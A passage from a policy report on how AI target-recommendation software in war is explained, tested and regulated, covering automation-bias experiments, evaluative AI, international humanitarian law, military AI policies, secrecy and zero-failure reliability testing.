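Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can follow advice. The software may withhold its recommendation until the user asks for it, impose a 30-second wait, or require the user to enter a decision first. According to Miller, Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that such designs slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with ordinary explanations. The designs did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. Le and colleagues list extra time and lower trust among the designs' drawbacks.

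Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice can also make them too attached to their own answer. In studies with radiologists, those who read an X-ray first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. The design had made them less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. This tradeoff might be worthwhile for a strike, because a commander can often look at a target again after a wrong refusal, but nobody can undo a wrong approval. It might not be for air defence, where wrongly rejecting a warning about an incoming missile can be fatal.

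This complicates the West Point result, because every participant in that experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The cadets' low rate of automation bias may therefore be partly due to the procedure, and they might have followed more wrong advice if they had seen it before answering. A Maven user who selects a target that the software has already boxed in yellow sees the software's suggestion before deciding.

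### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Miller proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI, in which the software usually makes no recommendation. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative. One argument for it comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

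Le and colleagues built a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight:

weight = log [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the earlier barracks example. Suppose a building is equally likely to be a barracks or a school. Trucks outside are twice as likely at a barracks as at a school, an old database entry that reads "barracks" is six times as likely at a barracks, and children playing in the yard are ten times as likely at a school.

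| Evidence | Weight for "barracks" |
|---|---|
| Trucks outside | +0.69 |
| Old database entry | +1.79 |
| Children playing in the yard | −2.30 |
| Total | +0.18 |

The total corresponds to odds of 1.2 to 1 that the building is a barracks, so a conventional system might display "Barracks, 55%" and list the trucks and the database entry as evidence. The evaluative screen also shows the children, the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. The formula lets users give less weight to evidence they consider unimportant. An analyst who knows the database entry is ten years old could set its weight to zero, which changes the total to −1.61, or odds of 5 to 1 that the building is a school.

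In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked people to predict whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants who saw the evidence for all three answers made better decisions than those who saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. They were less likely to choose the AI's answer when it was wrong, but also slightly less likely to choose it when it was right.

Later tests were less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that decisions did not improve significantly and that users engaged little with the evidence. The system it tested showed evidence only when users requested it, which may have made the evidence easy to ignore. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as without AI, but were not significantly more accurate.

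It is also uncertain how much time exploring the evidence adds. In the 2024 test, the design by Le and colleagues reportedly took no longer than the alternatives. But in Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. The results may differ because the recommendation group in the house-price experiments also had evidence to read. If a targeting staff that spends five minutes on each of 100 targets slowed down in the same proportion as Benk and Miller's participants, it would need about 14 hours instead of about 8.

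Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, so it suits a planned strike on a building much better than missile defence. Miller also accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. The approach also depends on the data the software has. If the old database entry is the only item on file, the column for evidence against "barracks" will be empty, and an officer may find that reassuring.

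*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building evaluative AI systems on computational argumentation, in which software represents claims and the arguments for and against them in a form it can calculate with. Several models with different sources could then produce arguments against one another's hypotheses. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open whether a user would have time to follow these arguments.

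### What these experiments cannot show about combat

In an experiment, nobody dies if a participant is wrong. Participants also know that researchers are studying their choices, which may make them more careful. A replica interface makes the screen realistic, but it can't reproduce exhaustion, fear or anger after an attack on a soldier's unit.

Most experiments are also short. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The algorithm in their own experiment was wrong about half the time, so participants were unlikely to become complacent. An analyst whose software has been right for three months may stop checking it, but a 12-minute survey cannot measure this effect or what Dobos and colleagues call moral deskilling, the gradual loss of the ability to make ethical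 decisions without the machine.

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate some biases. Miller cites research by Schulze and Hertwig, who found that many familiar errors of judgement become less common when people can practise a task and get feedback. Soldiers do practise, but feedback on a strike may arrive months later or never, especially about who was inside the building.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation. Georgia Tech (2026) points out that real targeting involves many people, who gather intelligence, compare options and assess the damage. Colleagues may catch an error that one person would miss, or each may assume that somebody else has checked. Kahn and colleagues note that if a procedure requires staff to trust the software more than it deserves, their reliance on it is a command failure. A test of individual bias would not find that failure.

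Speed adds to the problem. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September. The Israeli experiments tested how soldiers respond to a recommendation, but not how many a person can review in a day before the checks become a formality.

Reports from wars give more reason to worry about automation bias than the military experiments do. They include the reported overtrust in Maven before the Minab strike and +972's account of hasty approvals of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of Lavender were probably wrong and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. An officer could approve a target quickly under either explanation, so an outside observer cannot tell from speed alone whether the officer was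 deferring to the machine or following the commander's policy.

Armed forces could get better evidence from their own exercises. They could let staff use a system for several weeks, insert a few recommendations the organisers know to be wrong, and count how many the staff catch with and without explanations. They would also need to include enough sound recommendations to see whether the staff had just become more suspicious of everything.

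## What the laws of war and military policy require

An officer who tends to trust software has the same legal duties as one who tends to doubt it. International humanitarian law has three main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. They are written out most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states, binds them to the same basic rules.

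### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under the Protocol, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Labelling a building "barracks" is therefore not enough to justify an attack, because the troops may have left. The commander needs to know what evidence shows the building's current use and how old that evidence is, and the target record at Minab failed in this respect.

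The Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school, home or place of worship is not in military use. It doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these rules. If a force attacked 340 buildings that well-calibrated software had each rated 90 per cent likely to be a barracks, about 34 of them would be something else. A percentage also doesn't show whether another hour of watching could have removed the doubt, which matters legally because attackers must verify their targets as far as they can.

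Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander needs to see the expected harm and the expected advantage separately, because a single score already includes a judgement about how to weigh one against the other. Even a separate estimate of harm can mislead if it is an average. An estimate of four deaths could mean that four people are almost certainly in the building, or that there is a 10 per cent chance that 40 people are there (0.1 × 40 = 4). If the 40 are worshippers who gather once a week, the commander can avoid harming them by choosing another day, but only if the display shows more than the average.

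Article 57, the rule on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose destruction is likely to endanger civilians least, and a commander who sees only the top-ranked target cannot make that comparison.

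"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, argues that an armed force cannot create time pressure by using fast software and then use that pressure as an excuse for skipping checks. This argument is strong for a building that has stood in the same place for years, but much weaker for a mobile launcher that is about to fire, where the enemy sets the pace.

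### What lawyers infer about explanations

None of these rules mentions explainability or transparency. Lawyers who think the law requires them anyway base this on the duty to verify. They argue that a person can't verify a claim without knowing what it is based on, so a commander who acts on an unexplained recommendation has not verified it. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that users cannot comply with distinction and proportionality if they can't see how unreliable a system's inferences are.

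A commander can verify an AI recommendation without an explanation of it, for instance by sending a drone to look at the proposed target. Commanders have long relied on radar they could not build and on informants whose thoughts they could not know. In the Galić case of 2003, on the siege of Sarajevo, an international tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Both standards concern how people use information and do not require them to understand how a machine works.

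The legal case for transparency is therefore strongest for the data, since a commander who never asks about an image's age has hardly made reasonable use of it. The case is also strong for known limits and for assumptions that affect the estimate of civilian harm. It is weakest for the model's calculation, at least where an independent source can confirm the result. Where no such source exists, the case depends on whether tested reliability is enough on its own.

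The commander does not have to know all this personally. Because Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, one officer can check the imagery and another can check the estimate of harm, as long as each knows what the other has checked.

An explanation also matters after the attack, because many war crimes depend on what the accused knew. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors in a proportionality case must show that the accused knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. An officer who saw only "Barracks, 90%" can plead an honest mistake more easily than one whose screen also showed "latest image: 2013". The ICRC warns that how decision-support systems work and are used may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible. A commander who fears prosecution may prefer a screen with fewer details, so armed forces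 should not let users turn off warnings such as the image date.

### Do weapons reviews cover software that only advises?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not define these terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they include decision-support software.

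On a narrow reading of the requirement for legal review, software that only gives advice is not a weapon or method of warfare, because advice injures nobody. If it counted, maps, binoculars and headquarters spreadsheets might need review too. On a broad reading, software that determines whom an armed force considers attacking, and how fast, is part of its method of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software "kill chain", which links the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

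A sensible middle position is to review software whose output is used directly in decisions to attack. Lavender and Maven's target functions would then need a review, while a program that schedules aircraft maintenance would not. States have not agreed on this standard, but it fits the purpose of Article 36, which is to find legal problems before a system is used in war.

Such a review would have to judge the program use by use, which differs from the review of a bomb. A program that ranks targets is rarely unlawful in every use, so a single verdict of "lawful" or "unlawful" would be unhelpful. The lawyers might approve it for finding armoured vehicles in open country and reject it for identifying individuals in a city. To decide, they would need its thresholds, its assumed base rates and test results from similar places.

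They would also need to repeat the review after major changes, such as the replacement of Claude in Maven. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) already has such a rule for many autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve a weapon again, before formal development and before fielding, if new algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what they originally approved.

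Even if read broadly, Article 36 would provide little outside scrutiny, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so it conducts reviews under its own policy.

### Military principles compared

Several policies cover transparency more directly than the treaties do. In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it be "traceable". Directive 3000.09 repeats these principles and adds requirements for weapons. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in July 2024, includes a principle called "explainability and traceability". Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a principle of "understanding" in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and followed it in November 2024 with an internal rulebook, JSP 936. More than 50 states support the *Political Declaration on Responsible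 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US initiated in 2023.

| Policy | Wording | Recommendation software | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | Staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | Covered | Internal policy, which a June 2026 order may change |
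| Directive 3000.09 | Technology and data sources are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Covered only as part of a weapon system | Internal policy; a new version was due by 3 September 2026 |
| NATO principle | AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Covered | Political commitment by the allies |
| British principle | Systems and outputs are "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Covered | Internal policy, with JSP 936 as its rulebook |
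| Political Declaration | Methods, data and documentation are "transparent to and auditable by" relevant defence personnel | Covered | Not legally binding |

All five wordings include "appropriate" or "relevant", so each armed force decides who needs to understand what. The British wording is the most useful to an analyst because it explicitly covers outputs. A contractor could meet the American "traceable" principle by keeping good records of how it built and trained a model, without explaining to the analyst why one building ranks above another.

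The directive's phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" requires only that somebody can explain the technology. That person could be an engineer far from the front, and the operator's screen need not show an explanation. Another clause requires the screen to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to provide feedback on the system's status. But an operator can know that a system is working normally without knowing why it chose a target.

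The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, a category that, according to its glossary, includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator. The same ranking program could therefore be covered when it is built into a missile battery but not when it runs on an analyst's laptop.

Policies on human oversight also leave open what information the person overseeing the system must have. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An armed force could formally meet either standard by having an officer approve every strike, even if the officer had no information with which to check the AI's recommendations.

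Breaking an internal policy can end an officer's career or a contract. But none of these policies gives an injured civilian a right to see why a system recommended a strike.

### American rules under revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Public records do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Until it does, the 2023 text applies.

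The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The new memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and mentions neither explainability nor traceability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct the system. An officer could do that without knowing the reasons for any recommendation, for example by counting wrong labels each week and switching the software off when there were too many.

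This looks like a shift from understanding a system to controlling it, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, does not see "a dramatic break", according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, also sees more continuity than change. Much depends on the new directive. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if a rapid revision cut testing or weakened human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

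Committees in both houses of Congress want to add rules on military AI to the 2027 defence bill. The House version would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force, including software for planning and for developing targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close the gap between the rules for weapons and those for decision-support software.

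The Senate committee's version of the bill would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. "Logic" has a clear meaning for a program with written rules, but it is ambiguous for a neural network. A contractor might store the model and its inputs, which an investigator could rerun, or only a post-hoc explanation, which might not accurately describe how the model selected the target. The bill would be stronger if it required contractors to store the model and its inputs. The Pentagon office that would have to test these systems also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

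These were committee drafts, and Congress was still considering additions to the bill in early December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). Existing statutes focus on autonomous weapons. Congress has not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable those models must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

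### The European Union's civilian rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific than any of these military policies. It covers "high-risk" civilian uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps officials assess asylum claims. Sellers must design these systems to log events automatically and to let users interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard its output and must be aware of automation bias. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

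The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same ranking software to a police force and an army, only the police version can fall under the Act. The family of someone killed in an airstrike therefore cannot demand an explanation under the Act, although a rejected job applicant may be able to.

According to the Act's preamble, the EU's lawmakers made this exclusion because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But that law contains no comparable list of transparency duties, so the exclusion leaves the details to military policy, which uses general terms such as "appropriate" and "relevant". The Act could still serve as a model for a procurement contract, since logs, instructions and a way to disregard the output are as practical in a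 military headquarters as in a benefits office.

### Proposals for limits and the military case

The ICRC advises caution with decision-support systems, particularly those that make predictions or recommend courses of action, but does not want to ban them. It wants users to be "able to understand and challenge" the outputs, and proposes that armed forces put this requirement into technical standards. To challenge an output, a user must know the system's limits in the situation at hand and be free to reject its advice. An officer who sees every source may understand the output but still be unable to challenge it if they have to justify each refusal to an impatient superior.

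In June 2026, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots jointly called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The conditions for lifting it include meaningful human control at a speed people can manage, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability "in all systems".

The briefing also explains why better methods for explaining models would not be enough. It attributes opacity to the model, the data, the interaction between components, secrecy, and poor procedures, such as missing documents or too little time. A perfectly readable model would remove only the opacity in the model. Armed forces can reduce secrecy and improve procedures without any advance in computer science.

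The moratorium is weak because the phrase "the basis for" is ambiguous. If the phrase means the sole or main basis, the moratorium would formally stop few systems, because armed forces insist that people check every target. If it means any contribution, the moratorium would also stop software that warns an analyst about children in a yard.

Warnings about risks to civilians are central to the military case for AI decision support. Commanders must assess information from all available sources, but people cannot watch every video feed or read every report. Software that detects a school or recommends a smaller bomb could help them comply with the law, and the White House's memorandum cites "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among AI's benefits. An armed force that chose not to use a reliable tool it had for detecting civilians might violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

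This is a good argument for software that adds information, but a poor one for software that mainly lets a force attack more targets in a day. The same system can do both. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. If software replaces most of them, a commander gains speed but loses those checks. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions when the software improves. An expiry date on each restriction would partly address that concern.

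The strongest evidence for the military case would be a comparison of civilian harm with and without the software, for similar targets. No armed force appears to have published one. Without that comparison, the arguments for an outright moratorium and for unrestricted use both depend on guesses about how often the software prevents or causes mistakes.

### Who should see what

Demands for "transparency" often fail to specify who should receive the information. The table gives a reasonable division.

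| Who | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Age and type of sources, known limits, close alternatives | Informants' names, the model's weights |
| Internal reviewers | Inputs, assumptions, model version and logs | Information about unrelated operations |
| Courts | The evidence and reasons behind the disputed attack | Sources and methods that do not affect the case |
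| Allies | Provenance, confidence and test results for their intended use | Source code, identities of sources |
| The public | What the software is used for, who is responsible, overall error rates, findings on civilian deaths | Thresholds, proxies, sensor details |

Courts have ways to handle secret evidence. In US criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. In some British civil cases, a judge can hear evidence in a closed session where a security-cleared advocate represents the excluded party's interests. The advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with that party, who may be the only person able to explain, for example, that a phone call was innocent. The US government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which sometimes ends a civil case.

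Allies need information about the provenance of shared intelligence because each state is responsible for its own attacks, even if another state's software nominated the target. Without it, a commander who hears from two allies that a building is a barracks may mistake one satellite image for two independent sources. The allies could identify each source to one another only by an anonymous reference number. Matching numbers would show that two reports share a source without revealing the satellite or informant.

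### Would transparency help the enemy?

Armed forces have a serious reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knows how a system works can evade it. If software flags any large vehicle that stays within 500 metres of a base for more than six hours, an enemy who learns this rule can move a launcher every five hours. Test results can be just as useful to an enemy. If a report reveals that the system misses 40 per cent of vehicles under netting in heavy rain, the enemy can put its vehicles under netting and move them when it rains heavily.

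The argument for secrecy covers only some kinds of information. An enemy gains little from learning that two officers must approve each strike, that a lawyer reviewed the software, or that last year's strikes killed 40 civilians by mistake. Publishing an overall false alarm rate is also fairly harmless, though that rate can hide failures that affect small groups. Publishing rates for particular groups would reveal those failures, but could also show the enemy which disguise works best. Cleared reviewers should therefore see the detailed rates even when the public cannot.

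Secrecy also protects a system less than its owners may hope. An enemy can watch which vehicles come under attack and work out part of the rule. Researchers have shown that images altered to fool one neural network often fool others trained for the same task, so an attacker may not need access to the system itself. Details can also leak, as the SKYNET slides show. Internal reviewers are the people most likely to discover, before the enemy does, that a system works only while its rules stay secret.

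The usual reply to the secrecy argument is that a system can be reviewed without publishing its details. Reviewers with security clearance can examine thresholds and logs in a secure room, much as inspectors examine other secret weapons programmes. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but an armed force can limit that risk by recording who opens which file. Information given to operators at the front needs more care, because an enemy may capture their tablets. A tablet can show that an image is three days old without storing the model or its thresholds.

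Congress already receives restricted information of this kind about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence secretary must by law send its committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The defence act for 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Lawmakers could extend both duties to target-recommendation software without revealing anything to an enemy.

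Restricted review is a good answer to the fear of helping the enemy, but it does not satisfy everyone with a reason to ask. Reviewers inside an armed force may share its interest in avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell a thorough secret review from a superficial one. Publishing a redacted report helps with both problems. The US military published one on the Kunduz hospital attack, and readers could still learn about the missing no-strike list.

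## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because thermometers are usually right. Some philosophers think people can trust AI on the same grounds. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) discusses this theory in connection with weapons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes Durán and Jongsma's version for algorithms, in which people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding it.

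If this theory is right, a commander could be justified in accepting a recommendation with no stated reasons, provided the software had passed enough tests. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that supports the theory and applies it to medical AI, but warns against following a reliable system's recommendations blindly.

### Wood's argument

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that armed forces expect too much of explanations. Many autonomous weapons are simple and contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in defence gun identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading. Crews need to predict when these weapons will work and when they won't, and they can learn this in training without studying the software.

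Wood thinks the same is true of complex systems. Explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures. In combat, a short explanation will probably omit subtle factors that affected the output, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation.

Explanations may also create false assurance. Commanders might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that soldiers who have trained on one explainable system can safely operate another. Wood attributes the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 to poor teamwork between people and machines, which explainable software would not have fixed. Wood still wants designers and troubleshooters to have as much explainable AI as possible.

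The argument works better for autonomous weapons, such as a close-in gun, than for decision support systems such as Maven, which combines many kinds of data. Wood also uses "explanation" to mean an account of the system's reasoning, but users often need other information to predict a failure. For example, a planner can guess that software will mislabel a building whose record is ten years old, but only if the screen shows the record's age.

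*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, so different people may need different explanations. This supports Wood's distinction between engineers and users, but it implies that users need a different explanation rather than none. The risk of false assurance also applies to test results, since people can treat "99 per cent accurate" as a formality just as easily.

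### Treating software like a working dog

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque systems as handlers treat combat dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind but, after training with it, can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, including one for food nearby and one for something disgusting to roll in. A written description would not help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

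Under this proposal, a system's future handlers would take part in its training, try to trick or break it, and help repair it after failures. They would also be responsible for what it did, as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle.

The analogy is reasonable for a system that is opaque but fairly consistent, used by a small team that knows it well. Wood recognises several differences:

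- Networked software can repeat one error across many weapons, while a dog's mistake affects one place.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement. Software fails because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data, so its handlers need to watch for different signs.
- Soldiers can become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.
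- A dog can be sincere, but it is unclear whether software can.

Decision-support software raises further problems. A dog remains the same animal from one day to the next, but when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, some users were effectively given a different system. Maven also has far too many users for all of them to take part in its training. A dog's handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right, whereas an analyst may never learn who was in a building. Without that feedback, long experience may make analysts more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

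Wood accepts that explanations could help handlers who already know a system well, but thinks they could also dull the handlers' intuition. Wood believes only research on real teams can settle which effect is stronger.

### People also misreport their reasons

Human decision-makers are often wrong about why they made a choice. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they gave reasons such as "My mom uses Tide". In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped them. Participants noticed only 25 per cent of the swaps, and in the other cases they readily explained a choice they had not made.

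If commanders accept such explanations from officers, rejecting software because it cannot explain itself accurately may seem unfair. Kovite, a military lawyer, instead supports explainable AI because its explanations might one day be more accurate than people's.

One reply is that a stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. He said that a real attack would have involved more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut". Even if he acted on that feeling, another officer could have checked the radar.

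Asking for a reason can also expose a bad one. Before the attack on the Kunduz hospital, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. People on the ground answered that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. This reasoning assumed that the crew had the right building, which was what they needed to check. The attack went ahead, but the question gave everyone listening a chance to notice the problem.

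Armed forces can also retrain officers, and courts can punish them. The prospect of punishment may make an officer more careful, but it has no such effect on software. However, engineers can run software 1,000 times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a person. The experiments on human reasoning are therefore a good reason to accept imperfect explanations from software, but not a good reason to stop requiring explanations altogether.

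### How many error-free trials a claim needs

Suppose software fails in a share p of cases, and the outcome of each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. The general formula, which Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) use in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, is

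N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

where c is the confidence. For a failure rate below 1 per cent, N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without an error.

| Claimed failure rate | Error-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications, as a reminder that complications could still occur. A single software failure raises the number of trials needed to claim a rate below 1 per cent to 473.

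Stricter claims soon require very large numbers of trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of a safety system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The formula requires about 46,000 error-free trials for 99 per cent confidence.

These numbers assume independent trials, and military tests may not meet that assumption. If 300 test images show only ten buildings, and the software gets either all or none of the images of each building right, testers have only ten independent trials. Ten successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

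The formula also assumes that every case is equally difficult. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who apply it to software that estimates shoppers' ages, treat it as a rule of thumb because real cases differ in difficulty. They left out very young and very old people, whose ages are so far from the legal limit that including them would have made the software look better than it was. Including tanks parked in an open field in a test would likewise make a tank detector look better than it is.

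### A task that repeats

The case for relying on test results is strongest when software does the same measurable task many times, such as identifying vehicles in images. Pfaff agrees that reliability is a reasonable standard for this kind of work. People can also check such software fairly easily. Air Force official Cropsey says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators in narrow uses still have a good idea of what the results should look like. A written explanation of every detection would slow them down and probably add little.

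Testers still have to decide what counts as a failure. Wood imagines a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. It would score very well on a test that counted only hits. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations.

Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users become complacent. Suppose one system makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its wary users catch 24, leaving six. A better system makes ten, but its users have stopped checking carefully and catch two, leaving eight. This is a reason to test the software and its users together, not to buy worse software.

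### A task whose conditions change

A failure rate is an average over the conditions in which people use the software:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of cases in each condition × failure rate in that condition)

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call the mix of expected cases the operational profile. Suppose a vehicle detector fails in 0.5 per cent of cases in clear air and 20 per cent in dust. If 1 per cent of the test cases involve dust, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.7 per cent. In a campaign where 40 per cent of cases involve dust, the same software fails in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.3 per cent of cases.

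The 299 trials would probably not have revealed this weakness, because only about three would have involved dust and the detector would have had a 51 per cent chance of passing all three (0.8³). According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real use. The Air Force target-recognition program that failed when its sensor changed is an extreme example. Military Times reports that General Simpson called it "confidently wrong".

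Testers can deliberately look for difficult cases, but this does not give them a failure rate either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults would make almost no difference to users, while one common fault could matter a great deal.

Another option is to use a system only in the conditions in which it was tested. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that commanders can control even unsupervised weapons by setting limits before they deploy them. A force could similarly allow its vehicle detector to make recommendations only in clear air. But this works only if somebody knows that dust matters. Explanations can help, because an engineer who discovers that a detector relies on tracks in snow can predict that it will fail in summer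 before anyone tests it in those conditions. This supports Wood's view that explanations are most useful to engineers.

Department of Defense rules call for both tests and explanations. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testing on data that the developers have not seen, including examples unlike the training data, and further evaluation when the software or its surroundings change. Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does.

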